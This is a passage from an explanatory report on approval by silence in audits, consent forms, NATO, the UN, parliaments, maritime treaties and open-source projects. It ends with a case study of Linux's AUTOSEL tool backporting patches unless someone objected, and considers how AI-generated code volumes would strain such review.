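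Auditors also seem to have overestimated how well both forms worked. In *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, Armitage surveyed practising auditors, who estimated detection rates 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the experiments had found. They did correctly rate negative requests as the weaker evidence.

The older American standard let auditors rely on negative requests when the risk of error was low, the balances were small and numerous, and the auditors had no reason to think customers would ignore the letters. The clothing shop's accounts were also small and numerous, and 80% of its customers said nothing about a wrong balance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of listed companies in the United States, has since tightened the rule. Under its *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June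 2025, negative requests alone are not sufficient evidence. Auditors may still use them alongside other tests, for example when they have checked the company's controls and have good reason to expect few errors.

AS 2310 also requires auditors to follow up when a positive request goes unanswered and, if no reply comes, to find other evidence. Auditors can still use blank requests, and the PCAOB notes, as the experiments found, that these bring more reliable replies but fewer of them.

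The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has gone further and prohibited negative requests altogether. It introduced the ban when it revised its standard on confirmations in October 2023, and the ban covers audits of periods that began on or after 15 December 2024. The revised standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 505* (2025), was updated in October 2025 and is still in force. Ireland introduced the same ban with the same start date, according to CPA Ireland's *IAASA issue revised ISA (Ireland) 505*.

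The FRC's *External Confirmations (Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment)* (2023) justifies the ban by citing some enforcement cases in which auditors had relied on negative requests when a reply was unlikely even if something was wrong. All nine organisations that answered the FRC's consultation supported the ban. It changed little for British auditors because few of them used negative requests, as the accountants' institute ICAEW pointed out in its response, *FRC consultation on ISA (UK) 505 (Revised), External Confirmations* (2023). The international standard contained no such ban at the time.

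Silence is probably even harder to interpret now than it was in the 1970s. Many banks and other companies tell their customers not to answer unexpected letters about their accounts, because the sender may be a fraudster, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023). A customer who follows that advice will also ignore positive requests, which ask for a reply whether or not the customer agrees, but then the auditor at least knows that the balance is unconfirmed.

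### When silence did mean yes

None of the audit experiments asked the silent customers why they had not replied. Researchers who needed parents' permission to study schoolchildren did something close to this. They could use opt-out consent, where a child takes part unless a parent returns a form refusing, or opt-in consent, where a child takes part only if a parent returns a form agreeing.

*An Assessment of Active Versus Passive Methods for Obtaining Parental Consent* (Ellickson and Hawes, 1989) compared opt-in and opt-out consent at two junior high schools and examined why some parents did not reply. Under opt-out consent, parents who did not reply had usually made a conscious decision to approve. Under opt-in consent, most parents who did not reply also had no objection but had not returned the form. Requiring a signature therefore excluded children whose parents were willing to let them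 take part.

Getting those signatures takes a lot of work. *Innovative Strategies for Increasing Active Parental Consent in School-Based Drug Education Research* describes a later project that obtained replies from 77% of parents at 12 large inner-city schools, but only after an intensive campaign that relied on principals and teachers. The missing children are also not a random selection. Ellickson (1989), in *Limiting Nonresponse in Longitudinal Research*, found that opt-out consent helped keep pupils with poor grades or past drug use in a drug-prevention study across 30 schools. These were the pupils the programme most needed to reach.

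These results are more favorable to treating silence as approval than those of the audit experiments. Almost all the parents received the forms by post, but Ellickson and Hawes often needed further contact to get them to pay attention. The researchers recommended opt-out consent only with backup measures of that kind and privacy safeguards.

The parents also had an easier question to answer. They could decide whether they minded as soon as they understood the request, while the shop's customers had to find out whether a number was correct. For a maintainer, deciding whether the project should have a feature is like the parents' decision, but checking whether the code works is like the customers' task.

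## How do silence procedures work between governments and in parliaments?

Governments use silence procedures in bodies such as NATO and the United Nations. Some parliaments have a similar rule for laws that ministers make, except that stopping one takes a majority vote. Unlike the customers in the audit experiments, diplomats and legislators usually have staff to read what arrives. They often stay silent because objecting would harm their interests or would not succeed, rather than because nobody read the proposal.

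### How an ally breaks silence at NATO

NATO does not vote. According to NATO (2023), every decision since 1949 has rested on consensus, from the North Atlantic Council, its main political body, down to the smallest committee. Michel, in *NATO Decisionmaking*, describes how the silence procedure produces that consensus:

1. Allies discuss a proposal in their capitals, at NATO headquarters and in committees, partly to find out who might object.
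2. If some ambassadors cannot give their governments' positions by the end of a meeting, the secretary general or the committee's chair may circulate a written draft with a deadline.
3. An ally that objects "breaks silence" by notifying NATO's staff in writing before the deadline.
4. If nobody objects, the allies have approved the draft. If anyone does, it normally goes back to the same body for more negotiation.

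At NATO, a single objection blocks a proposal, and the secretary general cannot overrule it. NATO does not usually reveal who objected, although governments sometimes leak it. Governments cannot formally abstain, so one with reservations has to either block the proposal or let it through.

In February 2003, shortly before the Iraq war, the United States asked NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey. France, Germany and Belgium objected in the council. The secretary general then began a silence procedure, which required objectors to send him a formal letter before a deadline. All three did, according to *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (Gallis, 2003). Their objections were already known, so the deadline could only have changed the result by making them back down.

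Turkey then requested consultations itself, and the United States took the matter to a committee that France did not belong to. Germany dropped its objection, and Belgium, now isolated, dropped its own. Gallis, who relied mainly on interviews with officials, thinks the silence procedure works better against a single dissenter, who may decide not to send the letter for fear of standing alone.

### Why Greece did not object in 1999

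Greece came close to being that single dissenter when NATO went to war with Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Polls showed that about 95% of Greeks opposed the intervention, and the other allies knew the Greek government was very uncomfortable with it. Greece did not break silence on the decisions that authorised force, but it kept its own troops out of the combat.

Michel argues that a show of hands would probably have ended differently. The Greek government could hardly have voted for the war given so much domestic opposition, and a Greek vote against it might have led one or two other reluctant allies to vote no as well. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible. If he is right, the Greek government let the campaign go ahead under a silence rule but would have stopped it under a sign-off rule, even though its opinion was the same.

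By staying silent, Greece avoided obstructing allies who were set on military action, and its leaders avoided voting for a war that their own voters opposed. Gallis adds that the procedure can protect a government from press reports that it disagrees with its allies. All of these reasons apply whether or not the bombing was a good idea.

Greece still consented by Simmons's standard, although its silence hid serious doubts. A software maintainer who doubts a change may similarly stay silent to avoid holding up the rest of the team.

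### The UN General Assembly without meetings

The United Nations General Assembly normally adopts resolutions by consensus or majority vote. When the pandemic stopped it from meeting, it set up a temporary silence procedure through decision 74/544, which it adopted by silence on 27 March 2020.

According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the Assembly's president circulated a draft to all member states and gave them at least 72 hours to object by emailing a letter. If a state objected, the president told all the others that the silence had been broken and could send the draft back to its sponsors or to a facilitator. A revised version needed another round of silence. Voting was not technically possible, so a majority could no longer outvote a single objector.

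The UN General Assembly's *Decision 74/571* (2020) lists 37 resolutions and 34 decisions that passed this way between March and August 2020. States blocked at least four other texts:

- The United Nations' *Decisions/Resolutions Currently Under Silence Procedure* records that a declaration of solidarity over the pandemic failed on 2 April.
- Later that month, states blocked one Saudi and one Russian draft, according to The Business Standard's *Saudi, Russian resolutions on pandemic blocked at UN General Assembly*.
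- A United Nations notice dated 19 June reports an objection to a proposal that would have let the Assembly vote without meeting. The silence rule thus allowed a single state to prevent its replacement.

On these figures, at most 95% of the texts passed, but many were unlikely to meet opposition. Of the 37 resolutions, 21 were budget measures, mostly for peacekeeping missions. The Assembly's budget committee had already recommended these measures, and they all passed on 30 June. Several of the decisions postponed meetings, and three extended the silence procedure itself.

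The Assembly appeared to reach consensus on one resolution only because an objection came too late. The resolution, adopted on 20 April, called for fair access to any future COVID-19 vaccine. The United States opposed it, partly because it praised the World Health Organization, but tried to object only after the deadline, diplomats told the news agency AFP in a report carried by Rappler. The attempt only delayed the announcement by three hours.

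States that did not object to a text could still put their reservations on record. The United Nations list of adopted texts mentions an "explanation of position" from one member state on the vaccine resolution, and similar statements on other texts. Readers can therefore identify some of the states that had reservations but stayed silent. A project that approves changes by silence could likewise let reviewers record a doubt without blocking the change.

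In November 2020, the General Assembly voted 123 to 19, with 29 abstentions, to allow electronic voting in future emergencies. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *For Exceptional Circumstances, General Assembly Adopts Special Decision-Making Procedure*, India's representative defended the silence procedure, pointing out that the Assembly had used it to adopt more than 30 resolutions and that it gave every state equal power. But that equal power also let any one state block a text that all the others wanted.

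### When the argument happens before the deadline

The International Seabed Authority regulates deep-sea mining. Its Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, adopted 22 reports and recommendations by silence between 2020 and 2022, and members objected only once. The authority's *Decision making by consensus and the use of ‘silence procedure’* (2023) explains that the commission's procedure called for a full discussion of each draft first. The chair could start the three-day silence period once nobody had further comments.

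The one objection concerned guidance on environmental impact statements. The commission had discussed the guidance at three online meetings in July 2020, but two days into the silence period a member asked for more work on the text. The commission revised it and adopted it by silence about eight months later, in April 2021. Counting this as one objection leaves out everything the members changed in discussion.

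Still, the count does not show how carefully the members read the final drafts. Seven of the 22 texts, all reports on applications to extend exploration contracts, had the same deadline of 9 a.m. on 3 May 2021. There was also disagreement about what silence should cover. The commission's version had no limit on subject matter, but DSM Observer's *COVID-19 and the (ab)use of the silence procedure* (2020) notes that the authority's governing bodies had introduced approval by silence only for procedural and organisational matters.

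### How often parliaments object

Parliaments are easier to study because they publish their votes. In the United Kingdom, ministers make much of the detailed law through statutory instruments, under powers given by earlier acts. The negative procedure is a silence rule: an instrument becomes or remains law unless either House of Parliament votes to annul it, usually within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, which is a sign-off rule, an instrument needs a vote of approval. In a normal session, about three-quarters of instruments follow the negative procedure, according to *In the rush to prepare for Brexit parliamentary scrutiny will suffer*.

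The Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* counts only six negative instruments that the House of Commons has rejected since 1946: four in 1951, one in 1953 and one in 1979. According to w4mp's *Statutory Instruments made simple*, a guide for people who work for MPs, the Commons last rejected an affirmative instrument in 1969. Rejection is rare under both procedures, so the low count for negative instruments does not by itself show that the negative procedure leads to rubber-stamping.

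Hansard (1985), Parliament's official record, gives ministers' figures of 4,049 negative and 765 affirmative instruments for the five sessions from 1979–80 to 1983–84. The Commons annulled one of the negative instruments, as Hansard (1991) confirms, and rejected none of the affirmative ones. If it had rejected both kinds at the same rate, about 0.2 affirmative rejections would have been expected. There is therefore no reason to think from these figures that a required vote made rejection more likely, although there were too few rejections to rule out a modest difference.

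The House of Lords also rarely rejects instruments. A ministerial answer in Hansard (2002) lists one negative and two affirmative instruments that the House had rejected since 1945, with a warning that the records might be incomplete.

Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation* cites a 2016 lecture in which Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, said that one House or the other had rejected 17 of 170,000 instruments since 1950, or one in 10,000. His total averages about 2,600 a year, whereas fewer than 1,000 a year went through either procedure in the early 1980s, so it probably includes many instruments that neither House had the power to reject. The rate among those that Parliament could reject was probably two or three times higher, but still tiny.

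### What the parliamentary counts leave out

The number of rejections can understate how many members objected, because an MP who wants to annul a negative instrument has to table a motion, known as a prayer, and then get time for a debate. The UK Parliament's *Negative procedure* says that a prayer from the official opposition is likely to be debated, while one from an ordinary backbencher usually is not. The Hansard Society's *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* describes two contested instruments, one on trade with Northern Ireland and one blocking a Scottish law on gender recognition. Some MPs had noticed a problem and wanted to speak, but the Commons had debated neither instrument by the time the period for overturning them ran out.

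Party discipline affects both procedures. A government with a majority in the Commons can normally win an approval vote and defeat a prayer, whatever the quality of the instrument. Four of the six Commons rejections came in 1951, when governments had small majorities, which suggests that the size of the opposing vote mattered at least as much as any faults in the instruments. The Lords have held back because of convention. The *Strathclyde Review* (2015) describes one, dating from 1968, that they should reject instruments rarely or never, though not all members accepted it.

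Ministers may also change or withdraw an instrument before a vote because they expect opposition. If 20 of 100 draft instruments have a serious fault, for example, fear of defeat might lead ministers to correct 19 of them. Parliament might then reject one instrument or none, even though its power to object had removed nearly all the faults. It would reject just as few if nobody had read the instruments. Counts of rejections alone therefore cannot show what share of faults either procedure detects. Researchers would also have to compare early drafts with final ones or look for faults discovered later.

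The difference between the two procedures is clearer when there is too much to review. As the UK prepared to leave the European Union, 245 of the 442 instruments that ministers had laid for that purpose needed approval votes. These created a queue for debate, which the negative instruments did not. *In the rush to prepare for Brexit parliamentary scrutiny will suffer* reports that 118 of the 245 had not yet been debated or scheduled for debate in the Commons. At up to 90 minutes each, they could have taken 177 hours to debate, and the government cancelled a parliamentary holiday.

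### Higher bars for objecting in the EU and the US

In the European Union, the Commission can fill in the details of a law through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects in time. The Parliament can object only if a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, vote to do so, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against objecting. The Parliament still managed to reject detailed rules on information sheets for investment products in 2016, and the Commission revised them.

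In the United States, Congress usually needs more than a simple majority to block an arms sale. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president notifies Congress of a large sale, which can generally go ahead after 15 or 30 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him. U.S. agencies also have a silence rule for uncontroversial regulations, called the direct final rule.

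### The case for silence in maritime safety

The best argument for silence comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for shipping. Under its early treaties, an amendment took effect only after a share of the member governments, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. According to the IMO's *Conventions*, members adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to take effect. Governments put the changes into a new treaty in 1974.

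The new treaty introduced tacit acceptance. An amendment to most of its technical parts takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of governments object, or unless the objecting governments' fleets together make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. IMO amendments under this procedure now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

Amendments that still require explicit acceptance can take many years to enter into force. According to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*, a change to the organisation's founding treaty adopted in November 1991 took effect in December 2008. i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments* lists a set of 1971 oil-pollution amendments as still not in force.

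Inertia probably caused much of the old delay. If a third of governments had regularly opposed the amendments, they could have blocked them under the new rule as well. Many governments that never sent an acceptance may have had no objection, like parents who don't return a consent form. Tacit acceptance also keeps the main review, because governments still negotiate and adopt each amendment at an IMO meeting first. Silence replaces only the second step, in which each government had to confirm its acceptance separately.

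Maritime amendments also allow far more time than the other procedures, and a single government cannot stop them.

| Procedure | What stops a proposal | Time to object |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | One ally | Set by the chair |
| UN General Assembly, 2020 | One member state | At least 72 hours |
| UK negative procedure | A majority vote in either House | Usually 40 days |
| SOLAS technical amendments | More than a third of governments, or those with at least half of world tonnage | Two years by default, at least one |

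Tacit acceptance became controversial when members tried to use it for a much larger change, the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. When members met to adopt the framework in October 2025, some proposed requiring explicit acceptance. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by BIMCO, an association of shipping companies, points out that tacit acceptance had been the norm for 50 years and that the dates in the framework's text depended on it. With explicit acceptance, the framework would probably have taken effect much later, if at all.

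The difference mattered because, after adoption, opponents would need enough governments to object formally under tacit acceptance, but under explicit acceptance they would only need enough governments to do nothing.

Members never voted on that question. Instead, they passed Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. They postponed adoption again on 4 December 2026, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). A weaker compromise text will probably be the basis for further talks in April, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

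## When does lazy consensus work in open-source projects?

Lazy consensus works best when people who know the code have time to read each change and can easily undo a bad one. The best evidence comes from the review records and rules of large, successful projects in the years before coding agents. It shows fairly well who objected and how fast, but it doesn't include tests with deliberately planted errors, so it can't show how many faults everyone missed.

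### What silence can decide at Apache

Apache projects that use lazy consensus usually announce a plan on a public mailing list and wait 72 hours for objections. Apache OpenOffice explains that the wait allows for time zones and volunteers' other commitments, and advises waiting longer over a weekend. Objectors have to give a reason, as they do when vetoing code, and the Apache Software Foundation also expects them to be open to alternatives.

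Lazy consensus cannot approve code in a project that reviews every change before adding it, a policy called review-then-commit. Code in such a project needs votes, and according to the Apache Software Foundation, each vote in favour strongly implies "I have tested this patch myself, and found it good". The project can still use lazy consensus for other things, such as redesigning its website.

In its guidance for new projects, the Apache Software Foundation recommends lazy consensus for routine actions such as website updates, better documentation and dependency upgrades. A dependency upgrade, however, can bring in a lot of code that nobody on the project has read. The foundation also warns projects not to mistake silence for agreement, because it may hide confusion or apathy, and advises them to actively invite feedback.

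*How Apache Projects Use Consensus* (bimargulies, 2010) explains that Apache adapted its process from groups that meet face to face, such as Quakers. In those meetings, a moderator asks whether the group has reached consensus, and silence means that it has. Silence is harder to interpret on a mailing list, because some members may not have seen the question. Apache projects therefore tend to reserve lazy consensus for routine, reversible decisions and to vote on important ones, such as publishing a release.

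A release needs at least three explicit votes in favour from the project's management committee, and more votes for than against. Code accepted by silence therefore appears in an official release only after several people have voted for the release. But a release can contain hundreds of changes, so the voters are unlikely to reread each one.

### What happened when Apache's code went in first

Some projects let trusted developers add code immediately and have colleagues check it afterwards, a policy called commit-then-review. If a colleague vetoes the change, the project removes it. Apache's glossary, which InfoQ's *A case study of Apache peer/code review processes* (2007) quotes, describes this as a form of lazy consensus. It warns that the policy may let more bugs through than review-then-commit, because nobody has to review the code.

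Commit-then-review also depends on somebody choosing to read the change and speak up, though it isn't strictly a silence rule. The developers of Apache's web server adopted it in 1998 because, according to a slide titled *Commit-then-Review 1998*, the main developers' time was fragmented, reviews didn't fit the hours people worked, and contributions were unbalanced.

*Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008) compared the two policies using the web server's email archives and code history. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) improved the method and added five more projects. Its figures for the web server cover 1996 to 2005.

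| | Review-then-commit | Commit-then-review |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that drew a reply | 74% of about 4,600 | 8% of about 32,000 |
| Median number of reviewers replying | 2 | 1 |
| Time from first message to last, other things equal | Baseline | 37% shorter |
| Issues discussed per review, other things equal | Baseline | 26% fewer |

The 26% figure compares reviews with the same number of reviewers. In the same statistical model, a second reviewer increased the number of issues raised by about 46%. Commit-then-review usually drew one reviewer rather than two, so the model implies that a typical review under that policy raised only about half as many issues as one under review-then-commit.

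The researchers counted each place where a reviewer had interrupted the quoted code with a comment, so the count includes questions and mistaken objections and is not a count of confirmed defects. The two policies also applied to different people. Across the projects, contributors whose code went in before review had typically been involved for longer, so their changes may have contained fewer faults to discuss. The results fit the glossary's warning about bugs but do not prove it.

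Developers on these projects were expected to reply only when they had something to add, so Rigby and colleagues treat a reply to a commit as a sign that someone had found a potential problem. The other 92% of commits drew no reply. Other developers had presumably read some of these and found nothing wrong, but the number cannot be determined from the archives. Some had probably also been reviewed before they were committed.

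In projects that used commit-then-review, when a commit received a reply, the first one arrived within a median of two to four hours, and only 2% to 3% of issues came up more than a week after the commit. A 72-hour window would therefore have been long enough for most of the objections that reviewers made.

One Apache developer had feared that commit-then-review would turn into "commit-then-whatever". To test this, the researchers compared the number of commits each month with the number that drew a reply. The correlation was 0.80 for the Apache web server, which they took as a sign that reviewers kept up as activity rose. This is reasonable evidence against the fear, although reviewers could reply at a steady rate and still miss most faults. The correlation was only 0.16 in KDE, a large family of desktop programs, possibly because some of its projects did not use commit-then-review.

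The web server project relied heavily on a few reviewers. In a typical month 16 people replied to commits, but the most active reviewers took part in 72% of those reviews. One person's habits could also change a whole project. At Subversion, a tool for tracking versions of code, a developer set an example by reviewing every incoming patch, and 97% of patches got a reply, compared with only 34% at FreeBSD, an operating system.

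FreeBSD's developers responded only to contributors who seemed knowledgeable, and the project struggled to find reviewers with the right expertise. Developers across these projects said they would rather ignore a patch than rush through it and miss a flaw. That habit is sensible when ignored patches stay out of the code, but if silence had counted as approval, the 66% of FreeBSD patches that drew no reply would have been accepted.

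The researchers also describe a practice at Apache and Subversion in which silence does count as approval of code, which they call lazy review-then-commit. A core developer posts a change and asks for feedback by a certain time. If nobody responds, the developer assumes that others have reviewed the change and implicitly approved it. Apache's current rules do not allow this where review-then-commit is in effect. Silence is also weak evidence of review on projects where people deliberately ignore patches.

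### Rust asks named people first

The Rust programming language project combines a sign-off with a period of silence, mostly for decisions it does not want to reverse lightly. According to the Rust language team's *FCP decisions*, a team member or adviser starts the process, and a program posts a checkbox for each member. Once enough members tick their boxes, the final comment period (FCP) begins. The decision becomes final when the period ends, unless a member or adviser has raised a blocking concern.

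The period lasts ten calendar days, so that it includes at least five working days, and Rust advertises it widely. It is usually quiet. Several named people have already approved the change before the period starts, so everyone else's silence matters less than it does at Apache. As with the maritime amendments, silence comes after the main review and doesn't replace it.

Rust once required every member of the responsible team to tick a box before the final comment period began. Many members first read a proposal in full then, which suggests that asking each member to sign off prompted them to read it. But somebody had to chase those who hadn't answered, and one absent member could hold up the proposal.

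Rust then let the ten-day comment period begin without a tick from every member. In *PSA*, a forum thread about the change, a participant complained that colleagues no longer had a strong reason to track down people who were giving only "passive consent". Another complaint was that Rust had just approved a proposal before a member who had been busy the previous week could raise concerns. Every day, about 80 GitHub issues mentioning this member changed, and on most days the member didn't read them. Ten days was long enough to read the proposal, but the member had missed the notice among the others.

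These are the experiences of very few people, but they show that members can fail to object because they don't notice the proposal. One suggested remedy was for the software to remind each member repeatedly and give a clear deadline.

The Rust compiler team uses a lighter procedure for some proposals. One member seconds the proposal, and the others then have ten days to raise concerns. For decisions that need firmer agreement, a group of reviewers must sign off before the ten days start.

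Rust also limits how long one person can block a decision. If an objector won't withdraw a concern, someone can propose a way to resolve it. A language team member who wants to block that resolution must find a second member who agrees. The team revised this part of the process in April 2026. Apache sets no such limit on a valid veto of code.

### Why Chromium ended review after landing

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, used to let developers add some changes before anyone had reviewed them. The developer marked the change "TBR", for "to be reviewed", and named a reviewer who was supposed to read it afterwards. The old version of Chromium's *Code Reviews* said to do this rarely, mainly to undo a change that had broken the build, make mechanical edits across many files or update documentation. Urgency and slow reviewers were not valid reasons. The tag made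 a particular person responsible for the review, unlike a notice to a mailing list.

In practice the tag became unreliable. Gable (2018), in *RFC*, a proposal to simplify the system, pointed out that the tag did not track who needed to approve a change. The name in it did not have to match a reviewer's.

Charette (2018) wrote in *Changing policy for TBR of mechanical changes* that renaming something in a shared part of the code could mean notifying 50 owners (the people responsible for the affected directories) about a change on which they had practically no say. Charette had instead been tagging an owner who had already approved the change, because the tag switched off the check for the other owners' approval. A colleague guessed that the records were already full of such "fake" tags.

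Another developer objected that Charette's proposal would make the change look as if it still needed review. Chromium adopted the proposal within a week anyway, which spared 50 people a pointless message. But the tag could now mean either that a reviewer still had to read the change or that the review was over.

Since 24 March 2021, Chromium's software has no longer let developers skip code review or the owners' approval. The project announced this in advance in *Mandatory Code-Review and OWNERS*. It also planned to file a bug report automatically, from the last quarter of 2020, whenever somebody added a change with only their own approval.

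According to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*, unreviewed changes and missing owner approvals both affected the integrity of Chrome's source code, and developers had used the tag to get around the owners. The tag's withdrawal is good evidence that the project's leaders considered late review too risky. However, the announcement gives no count of bugs and mentions no security incident, so it is weak evidence of how many faults late review missed.

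The new rule has exceptions. A program called Rubber Stamper can replace the human reviewer when a change meets strict criteria for being harmless, for example when it cleanly undoes an earlier change. It never gives an owner's approval, because then one person could quietly undo a security fix. A few people can still bypass review in an emergency.

Required approvals also had problems. In October, Grieve (2024) announced in *PSA* that Chromium would by default stop requiring an owner's approval when one part of the code begins to use another. Grieve wrote that such approval sometimes made sense but was "more commonly just a rubber stamp review". Owners could keep the requirement for their own code.

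### Which conditions a flood of AI changes removes

Silence worked as approval in these projects because changes were few and small, reviewers knew the authors, and some people cared enough about the code to watch it. Discussion was also public, and developers could easily undo a mistake. The volume of AI-generated changes affects some of these conditions much more than others.

The web server averaged about nine commits a day. In the projects that used commit-then-review, the median reviewed commit changed between 12 and 35 lines. If all of the web server's commits were about that size, one person could follow the whole project by reading 100 to 300 lines a day. With ten times as many commits of that size, that person would have to read 1,000 to 3,000 lines. Reviewers' replies kept pace with activity when people wrote the code, but that gives little reason to expect the same at ten times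 the volume, particularly in a project where a few reviewers do most of the work.

A project can require agents to keep their changes small, as it does with people. Small changes are easier to understand, but splitting a large change into 20 small ones creates 20 notices. Rust's developers were already missing notices, and Chromium's were already complaining about them, when people wrote most of the changes. A machine that writes no code can also add to the load, for example by selecting existing patches for Linux.

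Too many changes also drive away the people who watch. Developers told Rigby and colleagues that they mostly review code that interests them and matches their expertise. They can pick out such changes when there are nine a day, but sorting through 90 may leave them little time for anything else. Lazy consensus requires people to watch events as they happen, which few volunteers could do at that volume.

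Knowing the author also helps reviewers less when an agent wrote the code. In the projects that used commit-then-review, the typical author of a reviewed commit had been around for one and a half to three and a half years, so colleagues had some idea how closely to read that person's work. When a trusted developer submits an agent's code under their own name, colleagues may trust it as much as code the developer wrote, even if the developer has barely read it.

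A project's public archive can show who proposed a change and who replied, however many changes people submit. Researchers can also use it to look for faults afterwards. The archive is less helpful to a maintainer who wants to know whether anyone has read a change, unless reviewers record that they have.

Undoing a single recent change remains easy, but it gets harder as other work builds on it. Even when Chromium allowed late review, it asked for a normal review before undoing a change that was more than a few days old or conflicted with newer code. The more changes a project accepts each day, the more of them may depend on a faulty one by the time somebody notices it. Undoing a change also can't reverse some of its effects. A maintainer could restore the missing file-size check in minutes, but an oversized upload might already have crashed the server.

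## What happened when machine-selected Linux patches were accepted by silence?

Few of the patches drew any reply, and at least two of them caused faults on users' computers. Nobody knows whether they did more harm than patches that people had chosen, because the available figures don't compare the two groups fairly.

Linux developers make their changes in the main version of the kernel, known as mainline. Many users run stable kernels instead, which are older versions that receive only fixes. Developers can tag a fix so that it also goes into the stable kernels, but many never do, so users of those kernels miss it. AUTOSEL, a tool that Sasha Levin and Julia Lawall presented in 2018, uses machine learning to look for untagged fixes. Levin runs AUTOSEL and maintains the stable kernels with Greg Kroah-Hartman.

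People wrote the patches and accepted them into mainline Linux. AUTOSEL only proposes backporting them, which means copying them into older versions. Backporting still carries a risk, because a patch may depend on another change that the older version lacks.

### How a patch gets in

In *AUTOSEL process*, a long argument on the kernel's mailing lists, Levin (2023) explained that the original tool checked which of about 10,000 common words appeared in a patch's description, then combined this with some measures of code quality to produce a score. Levin called the method "pretty stupid" and said the result depended mostly on the patch author's writing style.

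Levin emailed each selected patch to its author, to other people named in it and to the relevant mailing lists. If nobody objected, he put it in the queue for the next stable release. Automated tests ran on the queue, and reviewers had a second chance to comment before the release.

Reviewers had eight days to object to one patch before it reached users. It entered mainline on 28 February 2023, and Levin emailed it for review on 14 March. He added it to the queue five days later, on 19 March, and the first long-term kernel containing it came out on 22 March.

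The developers had agreed on seven days some years earlier. Biggers (2023) pointed out in the same thread that, in an earlier case, the seven days had covered everything from the email to the release, so a reviewer who took a week's holiday could miss the whole process.

### The objection that Levin missed

Eric Biggers, a kernel developer at Google, started the argument on the last weekend of February 2023. Levin had just emailed 21 patches for version 6.1, including one by Biggers that removed an unnecessary line of code that had looked like a bug but wasn't one. Biggers asked why anyone would backport the patch. Less than two hours later, he asked Levin to exclude all his work from AUTOSEL and said he would stop reviewing AUTOSEL's emails about his patches. Levin agreed to exclude his work.

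Biggers was also angry about an older case. In September 2022, AUTOSEL had selected a change to the driver for AMD graphics chips that had been in mainline for only four days. The change broke something that used to work, and Biggers spent hours tracing the problem. A bug report and a proposed fix were already public when Levin sent the email. Someone replied that the patch had problems, but Levin said he had missed the reply. The patch went into all the long-term kernels 12 days after entering mainline.

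In this case, a reviewer found the fault and objected in time, but the patch still went in. When silence counts as approval, an objection that nobody reads has no effect, whereas a rule requiring sign-off would have kept the patch out even though the reply was lost. Biggers later suggested software that would search the mailing lists for replies and bug reports before each release, which would have caught this objection.

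On 10 March, Biggers reported another failure. Versions 6.1 and 6.2 were crashing whenever a user removed a block device, such as a disk, because AUTOSEL had picked only the first and third patches of a series of three. Levin answered that the faulty patch had passed several rounds of review and testing, and blamed poor testing of stable releases. James Bottomley, another developer, thought everyone could agree that the crash wouldn't have happened if AUTOSEL had recognised the series.

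Ted Ts'o argued that developers who tag patches themselves are more likely to remember which ones belong together. But they make mistakes too. According to Kroah-Hartman, the big problems with that weekend's stable releases came from patches that people had tagged.

### What reviewers meant by not replying

Biggers generally answered AUTOSEL's emails only when he expected a patch to cause a problem. He wrote that his silence "isn't necessarily agreement that a patch is really suitable". Mark Brown, who also received the emails, said he could do little more than scan them for obvious harm. Slade Watkins tested the stable releases but ignored the emails unless somebody replied, because there were too many of them.

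The stable kernels are meant to take only worthwhile fixes, but reviewers were applying a lower standard. At best, their silence suggested that a patch looked harmless. A competent reviewer could read a useless patch and let it pass because objecting wasn't worth the trouble.

AUTOSEL also led one developer, Brown, to stop tagging fixes for the stable kernels, because the tool picked up so many more than he would have chosen. The stable maintainers lost his judgement about which fixes mattered.

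Tarreau (2023) doubted that better emails would bring more reviewers. He wrote in *AUTOSEL process* that the patches already went out twice for comment and the response was "a bit quiet". When he maintained the long-term 3.10 kernel, cutting about 600 candidate patches to 200 took him a full weekend of 16-hour days. He found that a tired reviewer eventually makes choices no better than a machine's.

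He also thought critics overlooked the harm of leaving fixes out. Everyone can see a bad patch that AUTOSEL proposes, but before the tool existed, nobody saw the fixes that were missing. Tarreau described users who spent time investigating a failure and then found that mainline already contained the fix. Levin said very few people wanted to do stable maintenance, and that he did it in his spare time.

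### Why the kernel kept the silence rule

Pavel Machek proposed that AUTOSEL's patches should need a positive reply from the author or the relevant maintainer. Kroah-Hartman refused because some groups of developers want nothing to do with the stable kernels and would never reply, which would leave their users without fixes.

Something like this had already happened with XFS, a file system whose maintainers opted out of AUTOSEL. Amir Goldstein recalled in *AUTOSEL process* that no XFS fixes reached the stable kernels for years afterwards because nobody did the work. Restarting that work took three maintainers and money. Goldstein had no data on whether users had been happier without the fixes than they would have been with occasional regressions, but he doubted it.

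Any developer or subsystem (a part of the kernel, such as networking or a file system) can still opt out. Their patches then stay out of the stable kernels unless someone asks for them. This suits developers who tag their fixes carefully, but if they don't, the result is likely to resemble what happened with XFS.

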